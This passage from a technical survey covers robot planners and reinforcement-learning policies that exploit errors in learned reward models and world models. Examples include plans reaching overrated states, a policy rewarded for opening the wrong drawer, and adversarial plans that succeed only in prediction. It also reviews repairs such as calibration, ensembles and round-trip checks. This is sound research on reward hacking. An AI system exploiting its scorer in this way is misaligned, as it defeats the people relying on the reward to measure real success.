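The planner can check this from its own weights. At high temperatures, λ√χ² equals the standard deviation of the scores, and it only falls as the temperature drops. So if the spread of the errors is at least as large as the spread of the scores, search can't guarantee any gain, and the best choice is to weight every proposal equally. This is the case in the kitchen, where the scores have a spread of 1.08 and the errors have a spread of 2.12.

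If the error spread σ in the kitchen were known to be at most 0.5, the best temperature would be 0.65. The rule would drop the route between the chairs and split the weight 37 to 63 between the other two, for a guaranteed gain of 0.43. Putting all the weight on the top-scored route would guarantee a gain of only 0.29. But the guarantee is only as reliable as the figure for σ. With the actual error of 4.5 on the laptop route, the same split has a true cost of 3.52, which is worse than no search.

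Hard exponential search has a much weaker guarantee, which gets worse with more samples. If scores are normally distributed, the best of N plans scores about √(2 log N) standard deviations above the average, while √χ² grows as √N. If the error spread is half the score spread, the guarantee is about 3.3 − 8.0 = −4.7 standard deviations with 256 proposals and about −46 with 10,000.

These are worst cases, in which all of the error falls on the winning plan. To see how often similar cases occur, Bakshi and Bose examined the proposals at 2,042 states along the cloned policy's path. When their rule was given the true error spread at each state, it never lost, and its average gain was between 0.05 and 0.53 standard deviations, depending on the setting. Hard exponential search gained more on average in ten of thirteen settings, but at its worst state it lost between 1.6 and 8.0 standard deviations.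 A planner that replans at every step has many chances to reach such a state.

Returns learned from comparisons have no fixed units, so the spread of their errors is awkward to state. Rescaling the true returns to fit the scores as closely as possible simplifies the condition. The planner can then certify a gain only if scores and true returns are positively correlated across its proposals. In the kitchen the correlation is −0.19, so the planner cannot certify a gain there.

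The theorem covers only one choice at one state, and a whole episode can go wrong in other ways. On the drawer task, the true gains from selection over an episode totaled −151 with the 500-label scorer and −373 with the human-label scorer, compared with +632 with the true reward, so the selection itself caused the failure. On the plate task, these gains stayed positive while the return fell, because the loss came after the 20-step horizon, where the theorem doesn't apply.

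### Accurate about the wrong pairs

Held-out accuracy is the usual check on a learned reward, but it was misleading for both the spring controller of Krupa and colleagues and the simulated robots of Tien and colleagues. The planner experiments suggest that one reason is that the check uses pairs of recorded clips, some from good runs and some from very noisy ones, while the planner has to rank 256 slight variations on a single plan.

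The drawer scorer trained on 500 labels had a held-out accuracy of 0.88, but its scores correlated at only 0.07 with the true returns of the planner's proposals. If the scores and returns both follow bell curves, it would put about 52 out of 100 pairs of proposals in the right order, compared with 50 by chance. The Hopper scorer's correlation with the true reward was higher on the proposals (0.66) than on the labelled data (0.08 per step).

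The correlation on the proposals, ρ, also determines what gentle search achieves. To a first approximation, the true gain is

Δ ≈ √2 ρ σ_J d, with d = √KL

where σ_J is the spread of the true returns and the KL divergence compares the planner's weights with equal ones. In eleven of thirteen settings this predicted the measured slope to within 6 per cent. As search gets harder, the true return keeps rising only while scores and returns remain positively correlated among the plans that the planner currently favours. For the two walkers, return rose until d was about 1 and then fell. On the drawer and plate tasks with 500 labels it fell from the start.

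One author labelled the 300 drawer pairs and could not tell 55 of them apart. Bakshi and Bose then trained new scorers with the true order in place of the human choices. With all 300 pairs, hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs, and it did equally well after they dropped 55 pairs at random. When they instead dropped the 55 pairs that the author had called ties, it never opened the drawer. The close pairs seem to contain the distinctions that a planner needs, and they are the ones that a person finds hardest to judge. Leaving them out also inflates the accuracy figure, because only the easier pairs remain.

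### Overrated states and lucky plans

Recordings of the failed runs show two kinds of failure. With the program's labels, the arm lifted its hand into a corner of the workspace that the training data never covered, and stayed there. The scorer's estimate of the episode rose sharply while the true return fell. As with the laptop, search found a region that the scorer overrated.

With the human labels, the arm pulled about ten centimetres in front of the handle without touching it. The scorer's estimate of the executed episode fell along with the true return, as it did on the plate task. Bakshi and Bose interpret this as the optimiser's curse. Suppose 256 plans are equally good and the scorer's errors have a standard deviation of 1. The plan that the planner picks will look about 2.8 better than average purely because of its error. At the next step the planner again picks a plan that looks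 good by chance, and the predicted gain is not realised.

They offer the two patterns as an interpretation of the data, not as proven mechanisms. The distinction is still useful in practice because a planner's log contains the scorer's estimate. Someone reading the log can see the estimate fall without knowing the true return, but could mistake a rising estimate for success.

Unfamiliar states alone don't explain the failures. On the window task, most states lay outside the labelled data even without search, yet search still helped. Adding noise to the cloned policy's plan reduced performance much less there than on the other tasks, and choosing among the noisy copies more than recovered the loss.

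### Comparing the fixes

All of these results are for hard search. The cautious ensemble scores each plan by the mean of five scorers minus their standard deviation.

| | Cheetah | Hopper | Drawer, 500 program labels | Drawer, 300 human labels | Plate, 500 program labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary MPPI | 262 | 356 | 504 (11/20) | 216 (0/20) | 436 (15/20) |
| χ² weights | 364 | 303 | 480 (5/10) | 211 (0/10) | 448 (7/10) |
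| Cautious ensemble | 295 | 374 | 801 (10/10) | 261 (1/10) | 406 (8/10) |
| χ² weights on the mean of five scorers | 485 | 448 | 538 (6/10) | 219 (0/10) | 360 (7/10) |
| χ² weights, automatic temperature | 521 | 569 | 650 (7/10) | 262 (0/10) | 662 (10/10) |
| χ² weights, temperature calibrated on 100 pairs | 357 | 539 | 840 (50/50) | 852 (50/50) | 959 (50/50) |

At a fixed temperature, χ² weights help mainly because they stay closer to equal weights than exponential weights do. When both are the same distance from equal weights, they give about the same true return.

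The cautious ensemble fixes the drawer task with program labels, where the arm reached overrated states on which the five scorers disagreed, but it doesn't help with the plate. An ensemble can only detect errors that its members don't share, and scorers trained on the same labels share many. Their disagreement understated the true error spread by a factor of up to 2.8. A shared error with a standard deviation of 2.6, plus independent errors with a standard deviation of 1, would be enough to produce that factor, because disagreement reflects only the independent errors.

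Language models have the same problem. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles reduced exploitation but didn't eliminate it, because all the members had similar error patterns. Ensembles whose members were pretrained separately did better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that an ensemble with enough members removes errors that average out to zero, but not errors the members share.

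Calibration measures the error where it matters. Somebody ranks 100 pairs of the planner's own proposals, and c is the share that the scorer puts in the same order. The estimated correlation is then

ρ̂ = sin(π(c − ½))

and the error spread is √(1 − ρ̂²) times the spread of the scores. If the scorer gets 60 pairs right, ρ̂ is 0.31 and the error spread is 95 per cent of the score spread, so the planner barely searches. At 75 pairs the figure is 71 per cent. If the scorer gets half or fewer right, the planner doesn't search at all. A hundred pairs is a small sample: when the true share is 60 per cent, counts from 50 to 70 are all quite likely.

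With this rule the arm succeeded in every run, up from 0 out of 20. But with the human labels, the planner did this by not searching, and the cloned policy scored higher without the planner in four of the five columns. The rule was also too cautious on the window task, where search helps.

The 100 pairs in the table were ranked by true return, which a deployed robot doesn't have. When the author who had labelled the training pairs also ranked the calibration pairs, the rule relied too heavily on the scorer, and the drawer opened in only 5 of 10 runs. With the other author's rankings, there was hardly any search and every run succeeded. Both authors had marked about 70 per cent of the pairs as ties, which made the scorer look better on the rest. Correcting for the ties raised the result with the first author's rankings to 10 out of 10. No correction can reveal a mistake shared by the scorer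 and the person checking it.

Choosing better data to label helped most. Bakshi and Bose trained a scorer on 250 program-labelled drawer pairs, ran the planner against it, and used the other 250 labels on the resulting episodes, much as El Hasnaouy and colleagues did with their second strategy. Hard search then scored 834 instead of 504, though it still failed in 2 of 10 runs. Adding the cautious ensemble raised the score to 975, above the cloned policy, and eliminated the failures. They tested this on only one task.

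The study is also limited because it ran entirely in simulation, used small scorer networks and usually ten runs for each figure, and took its human labels from its two authors.

### How many comparisons are enough

Adding more ordinary labels worked on the drawer task. Hard search scored 948 with 2,000 program labels, and gentle search stopped doing harm at about 1,200 labels. On the plate task, hard search scored 319 with 2,000 labels, no better than with 500. For rewards that are a weighted sum of features, Bakshi and Bose prove that the number of labels needed grows in proportion to how much more the proposals vary than the labelled pairs did, so noisier proposals need more labels.

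Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a ceiling for language models. If M is the number of comparisons and K the KL divergence allowed from the original model, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

A search budget K much larger than log M therefore brings no further gain and risks exploitation. Once the number of labels limits the gain, doubling it requires quadrupling log M, which means going from 100 comparisons to 100 million. The formula closely fitted experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, in which a large reward model stood in for people. It assumes that nobody knows in advance which options will matter. Labelling the planner's own trajectories avoids that assumption, which may be why 500 well-chosen labels could match 2,000 ordinary ones.

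### Picking the best of N

The simplest way to search with a scorer is best-of-N, which draws N candidates and executes the one with the highest score. It has become popular for robot policies that turn camera images and an instruction directly into actions. *RoboMonkey* (2025) reports for several such policies that the error of the chosen action falls steadily as N grows. That result assumes a perfect scorer, which always picks the candidate closest to the correct action.

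Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) prove in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that, with an imperfect learned score, quality declines once N passes a threshold. They also give an alternative that accepts or rejects candidates according to a χ² penalty, and prove that its quality does not decline as N grows. This method executes a single candidate drawn according to its weights. When Bakshi and Bose had their planner likewise draw one plan instead of averaging the plans, it did worse on the cheetah and drawer tasks.

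They also tested best-of-N, using noisy copies of the cloned policy's action as candidates. On the drawer task, a single noisy action scored 755, while picking the best of 16 with a verifier trained on 500 pairs scored 530. On the plate task, selection already hurt performance at N = 4. With a verifier trained on 2,000 pairs, best-of-N beat the single noisy action at every N.

A verifier can also fail when paired with a different policy. In *Scaling Verification Can Be More Effective than Scaling Policy Learning*, Kwok, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took RoboMonkey's verifier, which had learned from the actions of one policy, and used it to choose among those of another. On four familiar tasks, the second policy's average success rate was 41.5 per cent without a verifier and 7.5 per cent with this one. They attribute the drop to the change of policy and to a mismatch in format, because the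 verifier judges single steps and the new policy produces several at once. Their own verifier, which scores whole sequences and also chooses among rewordings of the instruction, raised the rate to 57 per cent.

The best counter-evidence comes from Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *DiVeR*. They trained a verifier on the successes and failures of the very policy whose actions it would rank, with extra weight on moments when the policy's candidates differed most. On ten long tasks, success kept rising with N:

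| Candidates | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 83.5% | 84.0% | 86.3% | 87.5% | 89.3% |

With 16 candidates, success on a real arm rose from 58.3 to 71.9 per cent. This fits the planner results, since the verifier had learned from the same kind of action it later ranked. The candidates were also actions the policy might have taken, so they were less likely to be strange than candidates made by adding noise. The experiment stops at 32 candidates, so it doesn't show whether a decline comes with more.

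One of Park and colleagues' baselines used no information about success. It chose the candidate in the densest cluster, which is in effect the most likely action. With 32 candidates it scored 82.3 per cent, slightly below taking one action at random from the policy.

### The wrong drawer

Optimisation can also exploit a scorer while the robot's success rate goes up. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained robot policies by reinforcement learning against large reward models that judge a run from camera images and an instruction. Such a policy does its searching during training, but the mathematics is the same as MPPI's, and the ideal result is the original distribution of runs reweighted by exp(reward/λ).

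One of the reward models, Robometer, had a good record in training. *Robometer* (2026) reports that while a robot was learning, an earlier model, RoboReward, correctly marked only 6 runs as successes and wrongly marked 45, often because the robot had handled the wrong object. Robometer marked 18 correctly and none wrongly.

In the new test, a simulated arm had to open the middle one of several drawers. Before training it succeeded 17.2 per cent of the time and opened the upper drawer instead 14.1 per cent of the time. The table shows the changes in percentage points:

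| Reward used in training | Success | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| The simulator's record of whether the task was done | +13.9 | +1.6 |

A team that watched only the success rate would have been satisfied with all three. Checking the reward model beforehand would not have revealed the problem either. A successful run had an 85 per cent chance of scoring above a failed one, but only a 54 per cent chance of scoring above a run that opened the wrong drawer. The 85 per cent figure mostly reflects runs in which the arm achieves very little, because these make up most of the failures and are easy to score low.

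Robometer's average scores also explain why training went wrong. Successes averaged 0.64, wrong-drawer runs 0.61, and all runs together 0.32. Under gentle optimisation, any outcome that scores above the overall average becomes more common, at a rate set by the difference. Here the differences are 0.32 and 0.29, so wrong-drawer runs increase almost as fast as successes even though they score slightly lower, and both replace runs that achieve nothing.

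Luo, Xu and colleagues turned this into a test that needs only runs of the untrained policy. The test flags a reward model if wrong-object runs score higher than the runs they would replace. Its predictions were correct in all nine of their studies, and in seven they made the prediction before training. In a block-stacking task, the test flagged one of three arrangements of the blocks. Training raised the share of wrong stacks from 20 to 69 per cent in that arrangement and eliminated them in the other two. Someone has to label the outcomes of at most a few hundred runs for the test, whereas a single training run includes 5,040.

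The effect also appeared on a real robot arm. In 120 trials per method, the policies trained on Robometer opened the wrong drawer 24.2 per cent of the time, compared with 10.0 per cent for those trained on the simulator's record and 8.3 per cent before training. The difference between the first two rates could plausibly be as small as 4 percentage points or as large as 25.

Their repair changes the images given to the reward model, Robometer. After each simulated run, the program puts every object that the instruction doesn't mention back where it started and renders the images again. Opening the upper drawer then earns no reward. On the real arm, policies trained this way opened the wrong drawer 10.8 per cent of the time and succeeded about as often as the other policies. The repair needs a simulator during training and a list of the objects that the instruction names. A simpler rule, which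 gave no reward whenever any other object moved, failed on the drawer task because successful runs also nudge the other drawers.

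## Plans that exploit errors in the predicted future

Bakshi and Bose let their planner predict with the simulator itself, so every error came from the scorer. Most planners have to predict with a learned world model, so even a perfect cost function scores futures that may never happen. If the model wrongly predicts that a robot can roll through a chair, the planner may choose a route across the kitchen that goes through the chair.

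Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, compare plans that exploit prediction errors with a known weakness of image classifiers. They optimised a mosaic of coloured blocks until a standard classifier labelled it a tabby cat with probability 0.99, though it looked nothing like one. Researchers call such an image an adversarial example. By analogy, a plan is adversarial if the world model predicts that it will reach the goal, but the robot misses the goal when it carries out the plan.

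### More search, worse plans

Tian and colleagues ran their main test with DINO-WM on Wall, a task in which an agent must go through a door to reach a goal in another room. The planner was CEM with 300 action sequences per round, and the cost was the usual latent distance to the goal. On 148 problems, they executed the plan from every round instead of only the last. Success peaked at 56 per cent after 11 rounds, then fell to 39 per cent after 30 and 28 per cent after 60. The predicted cost kept falling, but the true cost, which is the same distance measured on the image the simulator actually produced, rose after round 11.

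CEM keeps candidates with low predicted costs, whether they are good or the model has underestimated their cost. Early on, the candidates differ greatly in true cost, so ranking them mostly selects good ones. Later candidates are more alike, and the model's errors account for more of the remaining differences in predicted cost. At round 10, 85 per cent of a difference in predicted cost between two candidates carried over to their true costs, compared with 44 per cent at round 20.

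If the errors are unrelated to the true costs, the share that carries over is

Var(true cost) / (Var(true cost) + Var(error))

For this to drop from 85 to 44 per cent, the variance of the true costs has to shrink about sevenfold relative to that of the errors. This can happen even if the model gets no worse, because selecting good candidates leaves ones with similar true costs, and their ranking then depends mostly on the errors.

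### Problems solved and then lost

The adversarial rate measures how often this happens. It is the share of problems solved by the plan from at least one round that the final plan fails. On Wall, CEM solved 122 problems in at least one round, but its final plan failed on 64 of them, a rate of 52 per cent. Tian and colleagues measured thirteen combinations of world model, task and planner. Seven had rates between 14 and 68 per cent, and the other six had rates of at most 8 per cent. The seven include both CEM and MPPI, and three world models: DINO-WM, LeWM and JEPA-WM (another released model of the same kind).

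The rate somewhat overstates the damage. No round on Wall solved more than 83 problems, so any final round would have missed some of the 122. Many plans must have switched between success and failure from one round to the next. The fall from 83 solved problems to 58 is a more cautious measure. On Cube, where the rate was 16 per cent, success fell only from 68 to 64 per cent.

The model's own predictions give little warning. Tian and colleagues took the problems that CEM had already solved and tested whether various scores could separate later plans that failed from those that still worked. A result of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means guessing:

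| Score | Wall | Cube |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted cost | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Distance from the predicted final state to the nearest training image | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Best of several other novelty scores | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Largest planned action | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Share of actions outside the training range | 0.63 | 0.56 |

The planner searches for a plan whose predicted ending resembles the goal, and the goal is an ordinary image, so the predicted ending tends to look ordinary too. On Cube, 95 per cent of the adversarial plans had a predicted ending as close to the training data as a real image is. A check for unusual predictions would therefore miss nearly all of these plans.

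Limiting the actions to the training range doesn't solve the problem either. It lowered the adversarial rate on Wall to 37 per cent but left the rate on Cube at 16 per cent, because nearly all the actions there were already in range and the model mispredicted the effect of combining them.

### Two speeds in one data set

The high rate on Wall comes from a mismatch in the released training data. In the images, the agent moves two units for each unit of action, but in the stored positions it moves only one. The model learned both, so it underestimates by half how far an action moves the agent, and the adversarial plans use actions that are too large. The model's validation loss, its prediction error on recordings kept out of training, looked normal.

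When Tian and colleagues fine-tuned the model on corrected positions, CEM's success rose from 39 to 82 per cent and its adversarial rate fell to 5 per cent. Fine-tuning on the original positions barely helped. Four of the seven high rates come from Wall, so they may reflect that task's data more than world models in general. But faulty labels on Wall can't explain the rates on Cube and on Reacher, where CEM lost 47 per cent of the problems it had solved.

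Lowering a model's validation loss does not necessarily make a planner less likely to exploit its errors. Recalculating some internal statistics of the TwoRoom model cut its loss from 0.066 to 0.012, yet CEM's adversarial rate rose slightly, from 7 to 10 per cent. The loss is an average over recorded actions, while the planner uses the model on actions it chose because their predictions were favourable. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* addresses this mismatch by changing the training data. One of its methods fine-tunes the model on trajectories produced by planning, and another on expert trajectories altered to maximise the model's error.

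### Plans that the search never finds

A planner can fail by searching poorly as well as by searching too much. In *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation*, Yin, Xie and colleagues (2026) asked how many failures a different planner would avoid with the same world model, cost and number of predictions. They call these failures search errors.

Yin and colleagues instead made a small change to CEM. DINO-WM predicts one state for every block of five actions, but the standard planner draws all five independently. The draws largely cancel out, so the average action in a block has a standard deviation of 0.45, against 0.89 in the recordings, and the planner rarely tries a sustained push. They drew one action per block and held it for all five steps. Over nine combinations of model and task, failures fell from 135 to 61 in 1,188 episodes, so search errors caused at least 55 per cent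 of the original failures (at least 38 per cent, allowing for chance). With DINO-WM on Wall, success rose from 91.3 to 98.7 per cent.

That 55 per cent includes both good plans that the search missed and bad plans that the model overrated. Missed plans may be the more common of the two on Wall, because the standard procedure there replans and stops each search after 10 rounds, just before the decline that Tian and colleagues found. But bolder sampling can also lower success. Holding the actions did so on Push-T with another planner, which executes a single sampled plan instead of an average. In that test, 35.4 per cent of the planned five-step movements left the training range, compared with 0.7 per cent under CEM.

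### Why a slightly wrong model can be exploited

Bhamidipaty, Whitammer and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, ask whether a good enough model could rule exploitation out. They compare policies, which are rules for choosing actions in each state. Let J(π) be the expected discounted reward of policy π in reality, and J′(π) the reward that the world model predicts for it. The model is exploitable if there are two policies, π and π′, with

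J(π) > J(π′) and J′(π′) > J′(π)

so that the model prefers the worse one. Only the order matters. A model that overrates every policy by the same amount is safe, while a tiny error that swaps two policies makes the model exploitable.

The main theorem covers any set of policies with room to adjust every action probability slightly in any direction. On such a set, a model is exploitable unless its ranking of the policies exactly matches their true ranking, or all the policies have the same value either in the model or in reality.

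The proof compares, at each policy, the direction of change that raises the true value fastest with the direction that raises the predicted value fastest. If these directions differ at any policy, some small change raises one value and lowers the other, and the policies before and after that change are the pair in the definition. If the directions agree throughout the set, the two rankings must be identical, because values are ratios of polynomials in the action probabilities, and such functions agree everywhere if they agree in a small region.

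The theorem also holds among policies within any fixed distance of the best one, so considering only good policies doesn't help. The theorem does not cover a short list of fixed policies. For reward functions, an earlier result guarantees that nearly every such list allows a proxy that ranks the policies differently from the true reward without reversing a preference. Bhamidipaty and colleagues show that world models have no such guarantee. Their counterexample is little cause for concern, because it is a list of three policies that every possible model ranks in the same order, so no model could be exploited on it.

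### A safe horizon

The theorem establishes that a reversed pair exists, but the reversal may be tiny and a planner may never come across it. Bhamidipaty and colleagues therefore also define a graded version, in which a reversal counts only if both differences in value exceed a tolerance ε. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let δ be the largest total variation distance between the true and predicted distributions of the next state (0 if they are identical, 1 if they don't overlap). With a discount factor γ, the planner in effect looks 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead. No reversal larger than ε is possible if this number is at most

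H = [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

For ε = 1, the most reward a single step can earn, this simplifies to 1 + 1/√δ. A model with an error of at most 1 per cent is safe for 11 steps. To be safe for 101 steps, the error must be at most 0.01 per cent, so planning about ten times as far requires an error a hundred times smaller.

The formula's limit can't be lowered in general, because some models reach it exactly. Other models stay far below it. In two of the paper's small examples, the largest reversals were 0.66 against a limit of 8.79, and 4.35 against a limit of 8.52.

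The theorem is hard to apply to the planners in this section. DINO-WM and LeWM predict a single next state. If the world is deterministic and that prediction is off by a millimetre, the true and predicted distributions don't overlap, so δ is 1 and H is only 1 + ε. The theorem also assumes finitely many states and actions. It is more useful for understanding how errors accumulate than for choosing a planning horizon.

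Planning over a shorter horizon gives the planner fewer prediction errors to exploit, but often leaves the target out of reach. Alrasheed and colleagues found that world models predicting five steps ahead reliably guided the choice of actions only when the target was five to ten steps away, while the tasks took 16 to 53 steps. A predictor 81 times larger did not extend this range.

### Reading the actions back

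Unlike an adversarial image, a plan includes the actions that are supposed to produce the predicted result. In *ACID*, Seo, Kim and Kwak (2026) use these actions to test whether a prediction is realistic. If it is, an inverse dynamics model should recover the planned action from the predicted states. They add any mismatch between the planned and recovered actions to the planning cost, and report consistent improvements with four world models on six tasks.

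The round-trip check of Tian and colleagues adapts this idea to models that predict one state per block of five actions. It works as follows:

1. The world model predicts the state at the end of each block in a candidate plan.
2. A small network g looks at two consecutive predicted states and estimates the sum of the five actions between them. It has learned to do this from real recordings.
3. The planner compares the estimate with the actual sum of the planned actions. The average squared difference over all blocks is the residual r.
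4. The planner adds the residual to the predicted cost ĉ and ranks the candidates by the total:

ĉ + β (σ(ĉ)/σ(r)) r

Here σ is the standard deviation over the candidates in the current round. Dividing by σ(r) and multiplying by σ(ĉ) puts the two quantities on the same scale, so β is the only number left to choose.

The check uses the sum of the actions because two states five actions apart often don't determine the individual actions. Suppose an agent moves one unit for each unit of action. The blocks (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) and (3, 1, 1, 0, 0) both move it five units, so a network that sees only the start and end states can do no better than guess the average, say 1 for every action. The second block then has a squared error of 6 when compared action by action, even if the predicted future is perfect, but no error when the sums are compared. On TwoRoom, a network predicted the sums almost perfectly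 but the individual actions no better than a constant would.

The check works if the bad plan's residual exceeds the good plan's by enough to outweigh the advantage the model mistakenly gives the bad plan, even if the check can't identify an adversarial plan with certainty. In principle, it can miss an error that looks like a normal movement for the planned actions, such as a prediction that the gripper is holding the cube when the gripper has closed just beside it.

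### What the check repairs

These are the results for the final plan on Wall, with DINO-WM and without replanning:

| Method | Success |
|---|---|
| CEM, 60 rounds | 28% |
| CEM, 30 rounds | 39% |
| CEM, three times as many candidates | 45% |
| Actions limited to the training range | 52% |
| CEM, stopped at its best round | 56% |
| Penalty for disagreement among five predictors | 61% |
| Penalty on individual actions, as in ACID | 64% |
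| Round-trip check | 76% |
| CEM, model fine-tuned on corrected positions | 82% |

The check adds between 0.2 and 3.1 per cent to planning time. It doesn't require knowing which positions are faulty, but it performs slightly less well than correcting them. The ACID row uses ACID's target and weight with the smaller network from the round-trip check, so it isn't the original method.

Over all thirteen combinations, the check mostly helps where the adversarial rate is high:

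| World model, task and planner | Adversarial rate | Success alone | Success with the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM, Wall, MPPI | 68% | 24% | 55% |
| DINO-WM, Wall, CEM | 52% | 39% | 76% |
| LeWM, Reacher, CEM | 47% | 37% | 41% |
| JEPA-WM, Wall, MPPI | 32% | 56% | 94% |
| LeWM, Cube, MPPI | 17% | 62% | 72% |
| LeWM, Cube, CEM | 16% | 64% | 79% |
| JEPA-WM, Wall, CEM | 14% | 71% | 75% |
| LeWM, Push-T, CEM | 8% | 82% | 81% |
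| LeWM, TwoRoom, CEM | 7% | 77% | 81% |
| LeWM, TwoRoom, MPPI | 7% | 86% | 80% |
| JEPA-WM, Push-T, CEM | 6% | 67% | 52% |
| DINO-WM, Push-T, CEM | 0% | 92% | 88% |
| DINO-WM, PointMaze, CEM | 0% | 100% | 92% |

In five of the bottom six rows, success was lower with the check. Tian and colleagues recommend first measuring the adversarial rate on about 50 problems and omitting the check for planners with a low rate. Measuring the rate requires a simulator or a robot that can safely execute a plan from every round. The gain on Reacher was small despite its high rate, perhaps because the check suits the task poorly. Reacher's actions are torques on two joints, and their sum does not determine where the arm ends up.

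Replanning hides much of the problem. On Wall, where each search stops after 10 rounds, CEM succeeded 88 per cent of the time with a second plan and 89 per cent with the check. On Cube, the check still raised success from 70 to 81 per cent. A second plan also doesn't help if the first has already caused damage that can't be undone.

### An energy that penalises unfamiliar transitions

An older repair puts a learned energy next to the cost instead of in its place. Boney, Kannala and Ilin (2019), in *Regularizing Model-Based Planning with Energy-Based Models*, kept a known, handwritten reward and an ordinary world model, and had the planner maximise

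Σ [r(sₜ, aₜ) − αE(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)]

The energy E is trained on the same recordings as the world model, using the denoising loss described earlier. If the world model predicts a huge reward from an unusual movement, the energy should be high for that movement and offset some of the predicted reward. The reward still specifies the task, and the energy only indicates how far to trust the prediction.

This penalty is closely related to the round-trip check. If the energy is the negative log-probability of a transition, it splits into two parts:

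−log p(s, a, s′) = −log p(s, s′) − log p(a | s, s′)

The last term measures how well the action fits the two states. If errors are Gaussian, it is the squared difference between the planned action and the action inferred from the states, up to scale and a constant. The other term measures how common the movement between the states is, regardless of the action. Boney and colleagues' method therefore also penalises correct predictions about rarely visited places, which the round-trip check in principle does not.

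In tests on a simulated running robot, Half-Cheetah, using an existing set of world models trained on 300 episodes, the average return rose from 10,955 without the penalty to 13,052 with it. The standard deviation was nearly 3,000 in both cases. A simpler penalty, the error of a network trained to remove noise from transitions, reached 12,967, so the explicit energy added little there. The energy mattered more early in training. After five episodes, unpenalised plans had high predicted rewards but did not achieve them, while with the energy the predicted and actual rewards stayed close.

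On three tasks with fewer action dimensions, adding the energy to the existing world models brought no improvement, perhaps because the planner had fewer ways to find an error. Methods without the penalty also overtook this one on Half-Cheetah later in training. The paper suggests that the method lacked a way to explore, which is plausible because its planner keeps to familiar transitions. The weight α had to be tuned for each task, from 0.001 to 0.05, and was among the most sensitive settings. The approach also relies on the energy being high wherever data are missing, but the energy that Du and colleagues learned was often not high there (see "How far to trust an energy on unfamiliar states").

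### Two measurements of the same ending

*Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (Pham and Bera, 2026) adds a second description of the goal. Pham and Bera started from a single run on Push-T with LeWM, in which CEM found a plan with a latent cost of 4.40, lower than the 4.75 of an expert's plan. The largest action in the CEM plan was 2.32 times the largest in the expert's.

Their planner, LEAP, uses a small decoder to turn each predicted representation into ordinary numbers, such as positions and angles. The energy is

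E = ‖ẑ_H − z_g‖² + 10 × (average squared error of the decoded numbers)

where the second term compares the last two predicted states with the goal's numbers. Neither term can be negative, so the total is low only if both are. A future that resembles the goal in the representation but decodes to the wrong position gets a high energy.

Over four tasks, LEAP succeeded 94.8 per cent of the time, compared with 77.5 per cent for LeWM with CEM. The second term accounts for only part of that gain, because LEAP also searches by gradient descent and starts from the output of a network trained on expert recordings. A test with 50 trials per task separates the contributions:

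| Planner | Average success |
|---|---|
| CEM, latent distance | 77.0% |
| LEAP's search, latent distance only | 91.0% |
| LEAP's search, decoded numbers only | 52.0% |
| LEAP's search, both | 96.5% |

The new search and its starting points added 14 percentage points, and the decoded numbers added 5.5. The result also depended on the weight of 10, which Pham and Bera chose using 50-trial tests like these. With a weight of 1 or 3, success on Reacher fell from 86 to 68 per cent, and the four-task average was lower than without the second term. On Push-T, the task in their opening example, LEAP beat CEM by only two points.

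Both terms describe the same predicted future, so if the model predicts that the robot has passed through the wall, the representation and the decoded position can both place it at the goal. The second term mainly corrects faults in the latent distance, such as the false valleys in TwoRoom, while the round-trip check compares the prediction with the actions that are meant to cause it. Pham and Bera write that neither of their terms certifies that a plan stays near the training data. LEAP also needs the goal as both a picture and a list of numbers, so someone has to measure where everything should end up.

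## How far to trust an energy on unfamiliar states

Boney and colleagues' penalty works only if the energy is high wherever training data are missing. A rule that stops the robot when the energy exceeds a threshold depends on the same property, which is one of three things people can mean when they call an energy calibrated.

An energy gives correct probabilities if differences in energy match how often routes occur, so that a route whose energy is 2 higher than another's occurs about 7.4 (e²) times less often. It ranks routes correctly if the more common route always has the lower energy, regardless of the size of the difference. It is a reliable warning of unfamiliar states if they have higher energies than familiar ones. An energy can give correct probabilities for every route in the recordings and still be low for a staircase that never appeared in them.

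CEM only needs the energy to rank its own proposals correctly, which Bakshi and Bose's calibration test measures. MPPI also uses the size of the energy differences between proposals. A safety threshold needs the energy to indicate when a state is unfamiliar.

### An energy of 2 in three rooms

Many planning energies are conditional. They score an outcome y in a context x, such as the next state given the current one. Dai and Du write the probability as

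p(y | x) = exp(−E(x, y)) / Z(x)

where Z(x) adds up exp(−E) over the outcomes in that context alone. Adding a constant to every energy still changes no probability, but now each context can have its own constant, b(x). Maximum likelihood and ranking NCE fit only these probabilities, so they leave b(x) undetermined. In this example, the kitchen energies are shifted by +2 in the corridor and −2 in the pantry:

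| Outcome | Probability in every room | Kitchen | Corridor | Pantry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup stays upright | 0.867 | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| Cup tilts | 0.117 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Cup falls | 0.016 | 4 | 6 | 2 |

An energy of 2 corresponds to a tilted cup in the kitchen, an upright cup in the corridor and a fallen cup in the pantry. A rule that rejects any outcome with an energy above 3 works in the kitchen, but it rejects harmless tilting in the corridor and allows every fall in the pantry.

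The constant doesn't affect comparisons between outcomes in a single context. But a planner that adds energies along a path also adds the constants, which can differ from state to state. Ten steps in the pantry would have a total energy 20 lower than ten equally probable steps in the kitchen. Adding log Z(x) to each energy would fix this, but Z(x) is usually too hard to compute. Du and colleagues penalise the square of each energy during training, which discourages large constants without making them equal.

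*Scaling Transformer Energy-based Models For High Quality Image Synthesis* (Lee, Gladstone and Du, 2026) uses the same penalty because the overall level of the energies otherwise drifts during training. A threshold that suits one version of a model may therefore be wrong for the next.

### Where training doesn't reach

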